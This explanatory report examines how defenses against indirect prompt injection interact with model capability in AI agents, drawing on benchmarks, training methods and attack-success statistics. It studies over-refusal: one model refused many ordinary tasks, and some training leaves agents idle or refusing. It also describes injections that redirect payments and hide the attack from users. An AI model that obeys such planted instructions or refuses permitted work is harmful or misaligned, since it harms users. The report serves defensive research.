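# How defenses against prompt injection depend on the capability of an AI agent's model

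## Agents, prompt injection and the main kinds of defense

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The attacker places instructions in material the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from the person it works for. The name dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection (injection for short), in which the attacker never addresses the model directly. Instead, the model comes across the instructions in a web page, an email or a file while working for an honest user.

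Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until they finish a task. A tool is any outside function the model can ask for, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer, so a hidden instruction that would make a chatbot give a wrong answer can make an agent move money. Attackers already try this. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text designed to push AI agents into cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In October another security company, Barracuda, found phishing emails that target both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Sublime Security's *Prompt injection* page lists an invoice-fraud campaign from the same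 month with an injection aimed at agents that handle email.

### One run of an agent

In one task from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks an agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. The steps below follow the account of the agent loop in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025).

The run starts with two messages, one containing the developer's general guidance and the other the user's request. The software around the model passes it both messages and a description of each available tool. The model cannot open the file itself, so it outputs a structured request to call the file-reading tool. The software runs the tool, adds the file's text to the conversation as a new message, and passes the whole conversation back to the model. The model now has an amount and an account number, and it requests a payment. The software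 makes the payment and adds the confirmation to the conversation. On the next pass, the model replies to the user without requesting another tool, which ends the loop.

Now suppose an attacker has added an instruction to the file, next to the amount due, to send money to a different account. The model receives it in the same message as the genuine bill. If the model follows the instruction, its next payment request names the attacker's account, and the software carries out that request like any other. The user may never notice. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users tend to look only at an agent's final reply, which can read normally after a successful attack.

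According to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), an injection can make an agent either call a tool the user never asked for or call a legitimate tool with details the attacker chose. The second is hard to guard against in the bill example, because the user did ask for a payment and left the amount and the payee to the file. An agent that ignored everything in the file would be safe from the attack but unable to pay the bill. Removing the tools a task does not need does not always help either, because in 17% of the test cases that Debenedetti and colleagues built, the tools required for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack.

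### Why the model has no built-in boundary

A person paying a bill would see that an odd sentence in a document is part of the document and carries no authority. A language model has no reliable way to make this distinction. Costa and colleagues describe how the software joins all the messages into a single string before each call to the model. Labels in the string mark which parts came from the developer, the user, the model or a tool, but nothing forces the model to respect them.

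Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, called SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database executes it. Developers prevent this with parameterized queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the field's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, because a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts what follows a sequence of text.

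Training gives the labels some weight, but how much is an open question. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured this with probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that the probes could learn only how a label affects the activations. When they removed the labels from an ordinary conversation, the readings hardly changed. A passage's style affected the activations in much the same way as its label, and where the two disagreed, the readings usually matched the style. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group where the probes measured the least confusion about the source of the text to 70% in the group where they measured the most. This is good evidence that the missing boundary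 contributes to injection in practice, although probing requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models.

Some researchers are trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. An ordinary model converts a word into the same numbers whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the numbers for data, so that instructions and data differ from the moment they enter the model. The change does not require repeating pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, and it improved the model's separation of instructions from data even without safety training.

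### Where defenses act

Most defenses keep the model's basic design and change the model within it or add protections around it. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 41 defense papers published up to October 2025 and sorted the defenses into three families by where they intervene.

- Model-level defenses train the model to be less likely to follow injected instructions, for instance by teaching it an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions prevail.
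- Input defenses mark outside text so that the model can more easily tell it from instructions, or filter out passages that a detector classifies as an attack.
- Architectural defenses surround the model with software that restricts which actions untrusted content can cause, for instance by keeping that content away from the model that plans the actions, or by labeling data by how far it is trusted (information-flow control).

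Wang and colleagues count 18 of the papers as presenting defenses that act on the input or output text, 16 on the agent's actions, and only seven on the model. Three of those seven monitor the model's internal activations without retraining it. Other authors classify defenses differently. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) groups training with the input defenses, while Ma and colleagues place one training method among the input defenses and another among the architectural ones. These training methods all change the model's weights, so "model-level" describes them better.

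The families also offer different kinds of assurance. Training, marking and filtering lower the odds that an injection succeeds, but a cleverly worded one may still get through. A rule in ordinary software works the same way however the attacker phrases the text, which is why David C advises developers to put such safeguards ahead of attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. But a rule can also block legitimate actions. In the bill example, forbidding payments to any account the user has not named would stop the attacker, but it would also stop the honest payment, because the genuine payee's account number is in the file too.

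### Measuring attacks and costs

Any comparison of defenses therefore has to measure both security and usefulness. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Clean utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when no attack is present. Utility loss is the drop in clean utility, in percentage points, when a defense is added, and retained utility is clean utility with the defense divided by clean utility without it.

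A hypothetical example shows why the last two need separate names. A developer runs 100 ordinary tasks and 200 attack attempts on two models, first without a defense and then with one.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean utility without the defense | 80% | 40% |
| Clean utility with the defense | 60% | 20% |
| Utility cost | 20 points | 20 points |
| Retained utility | 75% | 50% |
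| Successful attacks without the defense | 50 of 200 (ASR 25%) | 30 of 200 (ASR 15%) |
| Successful attacks with the defense | 4 of 200 (ASR 2%) | 4 of 200 (ASR 2%) |

The defense lowers both models' utility by 20 points, which is a quarter of the stronger model's original score and half of the weaker one's. Comparing only the drop in points would make the defense look equally harmful to both.

In the undefended rows, the weaker model has the lower ASR. It might resist injections better, or it might try to obey them and fail. Capability, meaning how well a model does tasks when nobody is attacking it, can therefore affect ASR even when models resist injections equally well. Studies measure capability in different ways, including by clean utility without a defense.

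Attack success rates from different studies are often not comparable, because researchers count attempts and define success differently. Debenedetti and colleagues divide by the number of test cases, each of which pairs one user task with one attacker goal. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition and divide by every attempt that contestants made. A contestant who succeeded once in forty tries would therefore have a success rate of only 2.5%. Most of the competition's scenarios also counted an attack as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and concealed the attack in its final reply.

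### The AgentDojo benchmark

AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, is a benchmark (a standard set of tests) that researchers in this field use widely. It simulates four settings: a workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage; the team messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and online banking. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Each user task is paired with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 240 pairs for the workspace (40 tasks and 6 goals), 105 for Slack (21 and 5), 140 for travel (20 and 7) and 144 for banking (16 and 9), or 629 in all. Paying the bill is one of the banking tasks, and one of the goals paired with it is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

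Each setting contains invented data, with placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write something, such as the body of an email. For a security test, the benchmark fills the placeholders with attack text and lets the agent work on the user's task. One short program then checks whether the agent completed that task, and another checks whether it met the attacker's goal, for example by looking for a transfer in the simulated bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues used programs instead of a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a judging model. The benchmark measures clean utility by running the same tasks without an attack.

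The benchmark has grown since 2024. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) report that it has over 900 pairs. Part of the growth comes from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy in the US government's data catalog, whose developers fixed errors and wrote new workspace goals involving bulk data theft. The main version now includes those goals and most of the fixes. AgentDojo scores from different years may therefore be based on different tests.

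A more serious objection, from Wang and colleagues, is that most tasks in such benchmarks are fully specified in the user's request, whereas real agents often have to decide what to do next from what they read along the way. These easier tasks make a defense that cuts the agent off from outside content look better than it is, because the agent hardly needs that content. Defenses may therefore reduce utility more on messier work than they do on AgentDojo.

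### Static and adaptive attacks

The attack text matters as much as the tasks. A static attack uses the same text against every defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text in response to the defense. Debenedetti and colleagues argued from the start that a fixed set of attacks would not be enough, since it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops any particular one. Their own adaptive attack was limited to picking the most effective of four prepared texts for each test case.

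Ma and colleagues automated the revising. In AutoDojo, a second language model writes an injection, receives only its success rate, and tries again, for six rounds. They tested this on PIGuard, a filter trained to detect injections, protecting an agent that ran the small model GPT-4o-mini. The ASR was 0.0% for the static attack and 28.0% for the adaptive one. PIGuard also cut clean utility by a quarter to a half on every model they tried, because it removed harmless text that the agent needed.

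A low static ASR can also mislead when it results from the model's own resistance rather than the defense. When Ma and colleagues ran the static attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defense, it succeeded in 0.3% of cases, so any defense placed around that model would have looked excellent.

So the model inside the agent can matter as much as the defense around it, which raises two questions. The first is whether more capable models are easier or harder to inject. *AgentSys* (2026) suggests they are easier, because agents depend on a model's skill at following instructions and reasoning about context, and gains in those skills come with greater susceptibility to injection. The second is whether the same defense reduces a weaker model's usefulness more than a stronger one's.

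## Whether capability alone makes a model easier to inject

The case for "easier" in *AgentSys* rests largely on skill at following instructions. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, offer a similar argument as an intuition. In steps, it runs:

1. More capable models follow instructions better.
2. Injections are instructions.
3. So more capable models follow injections better.

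Step 1 is hard to dispute as a broad tendency, because most tests of capability give the model an instruction and score the response. Step 2 is true of how injections are worded, since most are commands. The conclusion still does not follow, because "follow instructions" means doing what the user asks in step 1 and doing what any text asks in step 3. A user who asks for a summary of an email has not asked the agent to carry out a command inside it, so an agent that does so has followed the user's instruction badly. If better models are better at following instructions in the step 1 sense, they should be harder to inject.

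The argument therefore holds only if models improve faster at carrying out instructions than at identifying whose instructions to follow.

### Knowing whose instructions count

A generally capable model can still be bad at treating instructions in its input as text to work on, and training can improve that skill without raising general capability. Chen and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 804 sentences that each gave an instruction, and asked it to rewrite each sentence more concisely. It rewrote only 19.8% of them correctly, although it scores 86.3% on MMLU, a standard exam-style test of knowledge. After training against injections, it rewrote 78.9% correctly, while its MMLU score was nearly unchanged at 85.9%.

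A model may also register the distinction and fail to act on it. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of prompts containing the same command. In one, the user asked the model to execute the command, and in the other, to summarize a note containing it. Probes trained on the internal activations of two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, could distinguish the versions. They scored about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer. Yet when the researchers altered this signal in layers 8 to 16 of Qwen, the model's choice of tool never changed. The same edit in layers 18 to 22 changed 82–98% of choices. So the information can be present in layers where it does not yet affect what the model does.

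A similar gap appears in behavior. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on injections in web pages and reports that some explicitly warned about an injection but followed it anyway. To resist an injection, a model has to recognize it and also base its next action on that recognition.

### Adoption and completion

Because a weak model may try to obey an injection and fail, it helps to split the ASR into two parts:

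**ASR = P(adopts the attacker's goal) × P(carries it out, given adoption)**

We call these the adoption rate and the completion rate. The equation is exact as long as the agent never meets the attacker's goal by accident. An agent that never opens the file with the injection counts as not adopting.

The argument above applies only to adoption. Completion should rise with capability whether or not adoption does, since an attacker's goal is a task like any other and may take several correct tool calls. The numbers below are invented to show how the two rates can combine.

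| Model | Clean utility | Adoption rate | Completion rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| B | 45% | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| C | 70% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| D | 85% | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| E | 92% | 2% | 98% | 2% |

The ASR rises from A to C and then drops, although the adoption rate never rises. The ASR rises from one model to the next whenever completion grows by a larger factor than adoption shrinks. From B to C, completion doubles while adoption falls by a sixth, so the ASR rises from 24% to 40%. From C to D, completion has little room to grow and adoption falls by more than half, so the ASR falls. Among highly capable models, then, differences in ASR come almost entirely from adoption.

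Models A and E have nearly the same ASR, but Model E rarely pursues the attacker's goal, while Model A pursues it more than half the time and usually fails to complete it. An attacker who chose an easier goal could therefore push Model A's ASR toward 60%.

A model close to model A exists. WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, measures how often an injection diverts the agent at any point and how often the agent finishes the attacker's task. Chen and colleagues ran several models on it, with 84 attack cases for each. The last column of the table below converts their percentages into counts.

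| Model | Clean utility | Diverted | Finished the attacker's task | Finished, out of those diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.0% | 53.6% | 0% | 0 of 45 |
| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 17.9% | 2.4% | 2 of 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.6% | 29.8% | 8.3% | 7 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 44.1% | 14.3% | 12 of 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.2% | 20.2% | 2.4% | 2 of 17 |

Injections diverted GPT-4o-mini more often than any other model in the table, yet counting only finished attacks would make it look perfectly secure. Whether a model finishes an attack depends on more than its competence. Llama 3.3 70B was the best of the five models at ordinary tasks but finished only two of the 17 attacks it started. Injections diverted GPT-5 with its reasoning switched off in 44.1% of cases, and it finished none of the attacks, although it completed 64.9% of the ordinary tasks. A capable agent may start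 on the attacker's task and then return to the user's.

AgentDojo results for small models call for the same caution. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.24% on the benchmark's easiest tasks, but it completed only 24.85% of the user's tasks while under attack. Further training raised task completion to 31.82% and cut the ASR to 0.91%, so a model can become more useful without a higher ASR.

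### Early evidence for inverse scaling

The belief that stronger models are easier to inject comes largely from results between 2022 and 2024. Researchers call this kind of effect inverse scaling, meaning that models get worse at something as they grow.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One of the 11 winning entries asked models to repeat or capitalize sentences and explicitly told them not to obey any commands inside those sentences. The smallest models could not do the basic task. Performance improved until models had used about 10²¹ arithmetic operations in training, then worsened in every series as larger models began to follow the commands. Most of the models had only gone through pretraining, so they had not been trained to distinguish whose instructions to follow. The worst performers at large scale were in two series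 with additional training from human feedback, which fits well with the argument that models better at following instructions are easier to inject. However, the contest scored this task by the probability a model gave to the right continuation, so part of the decline could reflect larger models being more confident in the same wrong answer.

Performance that falls as models grow can recover at larger sizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the contest's 11 tasks and found that performance recovered on six. With one worked example in the prompt, all the inverse trends became flat or U-shaped.

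In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) asked six families of models to translate questions, each preceded by an instruction to answer it instead. As a rough measure of successful translation, they counted how many outputs still ended in a question mark. When translating from English into German or French, OpenAI's older models did best at the middle sizes and much worse at the largest. Two later OpenAI models reversed the decline, and size cannot explain the improvement because they were as large as the largest older model. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that training on computer code may have helped the later models understand instructions. Other families had different curves, and the T5 models had no clear trend.

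Debenedetti and colleagues, who introduced AgentDojo in 2024, also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Their explanation was that less capable models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection has worked, not that more capable models are more inclined to obey. This difference in completion disappears once models can complete most tasks.

### Undefended models on MultiAgentDojo

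More recent models no longer become steadily easier to inject as capability increases. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to others. The rates below are for 949 attack cases per model, run without any architectural defense.

| Model | Clean utility | ASR | 95% interval for the ASR |
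|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 1.4–3.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.9–2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 21.9–27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 33.1–39.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0–0.4% |

The table resembles the invented example, with low rates at the bottom and top and high rates in between. It is not a scaling curve, because the models come from three developers and differ in training as well as capability. Even comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.5, which share a developer, does not isolate capability, because the newer model also had newer training.

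By a rough estimate, incompetence at the attacker's task explains only part of the gap between Flash Lite's ASR and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The estimate assumes that each model, once it adopts an attacker's goal, completes it as often as it completes ordinary tasks. Dividing ASR by clean utility then gives an adoption rate of about 8% for Flash Lite, 32% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46% for GPT-4.1. With Pro's completion rate, Flash Lite would have an ASR of about 6%, still far below Pro's 24.6%. But the assumption probably makes Flash Lite look more resistant than it is, because a weak agent may never reach the injected text and some of the attackers' goals may be harder than the average user task.

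Incompetence cannot explain the low rates of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. However, Fable 5 often refused tasks on safety grounds when no attack was present. Peters-Gill and colleagues counted refusals on 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, too many for every refusal to be an outright failure in the runs behind its 69.1% clean utility. They suspect that the model associates the benchmark with attacks. If so, some of its resistance may come from recognizing the benchmark and might not carry over to real work. They also warn against treating GPT-5.5's 0.0% as immunity, because stronger adaptive attacks could still succeed.

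### Comparisons within a model family

Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences in training. Chen and colleagues compared three Llama models without defensive training, listed here from least to most able to follow instructions: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. (8B and 70B mean 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.) The researchers would have preferred to train models of different sizes identically but lacked the resources, so they assumed that models in one series had similar training.

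The strongest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest attack success rate (ASR) on every benchmark in the comparison. Its ASR was 95.7% on AlpacaFarm, where the model only has to respond to an extra instruction in the text. On AgentDojo, where a successful attack requires correct tool calls, its ASR was 14.7% with a reminder of the user's task placed after the tool output. Stronger models' greater ability to complete injected tasks does not easily explain the whole pattern, because responding to one short instruction, as in AlpacaFarm, takes little competence.

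Still, three models are weak evidence of a trend. Two of them are the same size, so the difference between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B must come from something other than scale, most likely training. This supports the idea that training a model to follow instructions better can make it easier to inject if it isn't also taught whose instructions to follow, but not the idea that size has this effect. After defensive training, the ASR fell for all three models.

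Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a larger set of model sizes in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*. A ranker orders documents by relevance, and search engines can use a language model as one. Each model first chose the more relevant of two documents. The researchers then added an injection to the rejected document and asked again, counting the attack as successful if the model switched. One type of injection was a direct instruction to pick the document, and the other redefined "relevant". Each figure below comes from 4,096 comparisons, with the injection at the end of the document.

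| Model | ASR, direct command | ASR, redefined relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 99.1% | 71.0% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable, and the Gemma results for direct commands show this about as clearly as any in the literature. The Qwen models don't follow the pattern consistently. The smallest one obeyed direct commands almost every time. With redefined relevance, vulnerability fell from the smallest model to the second smallest but rose from the 8B model to the 14B.

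A ranker has no tools to operate, so it can carry out the attack by naming a document. Any model that can answer in the right format should have a high completion rate, so these figures are closer to a measure of adoption than most agent results are. This makes the Gemma result stronger evidence for the "easier" argument, but of little use for estimating how often an agent would finish a harder attack.

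A weak model can look safe because it does its task badly. Yin and colleagues also measured the quality of complete rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma-3 1B scored 0.23, less than half the 0.51 of BM25, an older keyword-matching method. Injections barely changed its score, since there was little quality to lose and the model apparently could not do what the attacker wanted either. By contrast, Flan-T5-Large, an older model with about 0.8 billion parameters, scored 0.66, and injections did not lower its score. Its average ASR was 3.2%, counting only the two test formats in which it gave valid answers, and a version almost four times larger had practically the same rate. Yin and colleagues think its resistance probably comes from its design, in which a separate component processes the whole input before the model begins its answer.

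Fisher, who runs a one-person company, reported an informal test on the forum LessWrong in which larger Nvidia models were less vulnerable. Injections compromised the smallest of the three Nemotron 3 models in 30 of 32 trials (94%), the middle one in 75 of 90 (83%) and the largest in 31 of 90 (34%). Two OpenAI models, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, were each compromised in 80 of 90 trials, so close to the maximum that a difference between them would be hard to detect. The test is weak evidence because the samples are small and one person designed and scored it. Fisher attributes the Nemotron result to developers putting more effort into hardening their flagship models. That is plausible, and it would undermine any comparison within a model family that treats size as the only difference.

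### Comparisons across many models

A strong general effect of capability should be visible across enough models, despite differences in training. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models as command-line agents on 40 long tasks and 56 kinds of attack. The ASR ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Its correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, was −0.28, so more capable models tended to have slightly lower rates. With only 19 models, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. The correlation also measures only how well a straight line fits, so it could be weak if the rate rose and then fell with capability.

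The number of steps a model took on ordinary tasks was a better predictor. Models that took more steps tended to have higher ASRs, with a correlation of about 0.50. Among runs by the same model, length made no difference, so longer runs probably aren't risky simply because they give an injection more chances. Something else about the models that take many steps may make them vulnerable.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that injections worked against small models in 4.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for medium models, 1.2% for large ones and 0.6% for closed-source ones. The format of the web page mattered more than model size. Injections worked in 3.9% of cases when the models received the page as plain text, and in 0.2% when they received the raw response from the server. Many models failed on the raw response before they produced anything usable, so the low figure is not evidence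 of resistance. Small models were especially vulnerable with the simpler formats. This fits the decomposition, because a weak model has one less way to fail at the attacker's task when the page is easy to process. Dziemian and colleagues likewise concluded from their competition that model family and training affected robustness more than raw capability.

None of these comparisons changes capability while holding training fixed. The closest experiment is to run one model with different amounts of reasoning, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-5. Going from no reasoning to the high setting raised its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 68.6% to 85.1%. Its ASR on AgentDojo was 0.3% without reasoning and 0.2% at the high setting. On SEP, a test that puts an unrelated instruction into text the model has to process, its ASR was 52.8% without reasoning, 64.5% at the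 low setting and 52.6% at the high setting. On WASP, the share of attacks that diverted the agent fell from 44.1% without reasoning to zero at both the low and high settings.

More reasoning therefore made GPT-5 much better at hard questions and, at the high setting, no easier to inject on any of these three tests. The comparison varied how long the model reasoned, not its size or training, and AgentDojo's rates were already too low to fall much further. But if better problem-solving made models more likely to follow injected instructions, SEP had plenty of room to show the effect.

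## Training models to rank instructions by their source

Capability alone does not determine whose instructions a model follows, so developers also train models to rank instructions by their source. The best-known approach is the instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version as ranking the system message from the model's provider first, the user's message second, and whatever a tool returns third. OpenAI has since added a rank for developers who build applications on its models, so the order is now system, developer, user, tool.

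### What the ranking requires

Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a procedure. Start with every response the model could give, and keep only those that satisfy the highest-ranked message. Then go down the ranks, narrowing the set each time, but skip any rank whose instructions would leave nothing. If Bᵢ is the set left after rank i, and Cᵢ is the set of responses that rank i's instructions allow, then:

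**Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁**

Suppose the system message requires output in JSON, a data format, and the user wants the word "kiwi" to appear. These requests are compatible, so the model should follow both. If the user wants ordinary prose instead of JSON, no response can satisfy both messages, and the model should follow the system message and use JSON.

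Taken literally, this rule allows some injections. If the bill in the earlier example contained an instruction to make a second payment, that instruction would not conflict with the user's request, because the agent can make both payments. An agent following the rule would therefore obey the attacker. A developer can prevent this with a higher-ranked instruction that forbids any action the user did not ask for. Chen and colleagues, who developed Meta-SecAlign, use a stricter rule, under which the model treats outside content only as data and never as instructions. This rule also has a drawback, because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a to-do list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot protect an agent that has to decide which parts of its input to follow.

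### Building the conflicts

Training on the hierarchy requires many examples in which a low-ranked message contradicts a high-ranked one, and a reliable grade for each response. Guo and colleagues identify several ways this can go wrong. A model may fail because the task was hard, even though it correctly identified which message had priority. If another language model does the grading, the model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. It can also learn a shortcut, such as refusing anything that mentions a password.

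Researchers designed IH-Challenge, a training set that OpenAI released in March 2026, to avoid these problems. Each task starts as a skeleton with a high-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks the response. The instructions are easy to follow, such as including a certain word or never revealing a PIN. A language model drafts the skeletons. The researchers keep those whose program correctly sorts sample responses into passes and failures, then review them by hand. Attack text can go only in the slot, so the check stays valid whatever the attacker writes.

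During training, a second model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It drafts a message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, receives the result of the check, and revises the draft until it stops or runs out of tries. The model in training produces several responses to the final draft, and the program grades each one. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward, makes the passing responses more likely. The attacking model never changes, but its messages get harder to resist because it keeps testing them on a model that is improving. Guo and colleagues also mix in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the model's other skills.

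### How over-refusal arises

The program checks only whether a response satisfies the high-ranked instruction. Unless something else in training offsets it, this reward encourages over-refusal. A model that refuses every request involving a PIN never reveals the PIN, so it earns the full reward even though it is useless to someone with a legitimate question.

To guard against needless refusals, Guo and colleagues include a group of tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden. In one, the system message contains a password and a note that it is not confidential. The model fails if it refuses to reveal the password.

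A version trained without these tasks was slightly more robust on average, at 95.7% instead of 94.1%, so a developer who measured only robustness would have chosen it. But its score for avoiding over-refusal was 83.1% instead of 95.0%, and its helpfulness in safety-related conversations was 61.3% instead of 77.3%.

### What the training achieved

In these experiments, training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks of conflicting instructions from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond stayed at 83%, but it lost some usefulness in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%.

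Most of the training tasks concern words, formats and secrets rather than an agent's actions, but the training still improved resistance to injections. On an internal OpenAI test, in which attacks try to make an agent send malicious emails or do other harm, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%. The internal test uses fixed attacks, so a perfect score is little evidence that the model would resist an attacker who adapts.

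Guo and colleagues therefore paid 127 people to attack the original and trained models and revise their attempts, usually with a bounty of $510 for those who succeeded at a given task. The attackers broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). These were direct attacks on tasks from IH-Challenge itself, so the result shows how the trained model handles new attackers only on familiar kinds of tasks. An automated attacker's success rate against the trained model started low and kept climbing as the attacker trained.

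### Training the attacker as well

OpenAI next trained the attacker as well. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that trains by attacking a varied group of other models while they train to resist it. OpenAI ran this training at the scale of some of its largest reinforcement learning runs and used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Weaker predecessors had helped train each production model since GPT-5.2.

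The examples also look more like an agent's work than those in IH-Challenge. The software pauses an agent partway through an ordinary task and lets the attacker change one tool result or a few unimportant files. The attacker cannot change privileged files and gets no reward for an attack that breaks the rules. The agent then resumes, and its reward depends on both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. This discourages over-refusal, because an agent that stops at the first suspicious sentence doesn't finish the task.

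### Preference training

SecAlign, an earlier method by several of the researchers behind Meta-SecAlign, trains similar behavior without a live attacker. It uses preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the user asks for a recipe, and the data contains the name of the dish followed by an unrelated question about yoga. The preferred response gives the recipe, while the rejected one answers the yoga question.

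For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

**loss = −log σ(β log [π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])**

π is the probability the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how much the difference counts. The loss falls when the preferred response has gained more probability than the rejected one, relative to the original model. Comparing with the original model discourages changes unrelated to what the training is meant to teach.

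SecAlign's training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction before the agent starts work is the user's request, so the agent often did nothing. SecAlign cut the number of AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 58 of 97 to 6. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0%, but an agent that rarely acts would have a low ASR even if it couldn't recognize injected instructions.

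Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts about half the injected instructions at the start of the data, which by itself raised clean utility on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 84.5%. It also uses the original model's own answers as the preferred and rejected responses, so that the model is not trained to imitate another model's style. Answers from the much stronger GPT-5 gave less protection, with an attack success rate of 36.2% on SEP, compared with 4.0% for the model's own answers.

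### Meta-SecAlign at different sizes

Chen and colleagues applied the method to five models. The table gives results before and after training for the four with full AgentDojo figures.

| Model | Parameters | Clean utility, AgentDojo | ASR, AgentDojo | ASR, SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 43.3% → 42.3% | 3.4% → 0.7% | 97.3% → 5.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 89.7% → 87.6% | 26.7% → 2.2% | 98.9% → 6.4% |
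| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 59.8% → 84.5% | 14.7% → 1.9% | 99.7% → 4.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion, 17 billion active at a time | 56.7% → 54.6% | 4.9% → 1.2% | 96.2% → 5.4% |

After training, the smallest model completed one fewer of the 97 tasks, and Qwen3.6 27B and Scout each completed two fewer. All three kept at least 96% of their clean utility, so there is no sign here that model-level training reduces usefulness more in weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B improved because it no longer looped or failed to produce usable tool calls. Chen and colleagues could not determine why its behavior changed.

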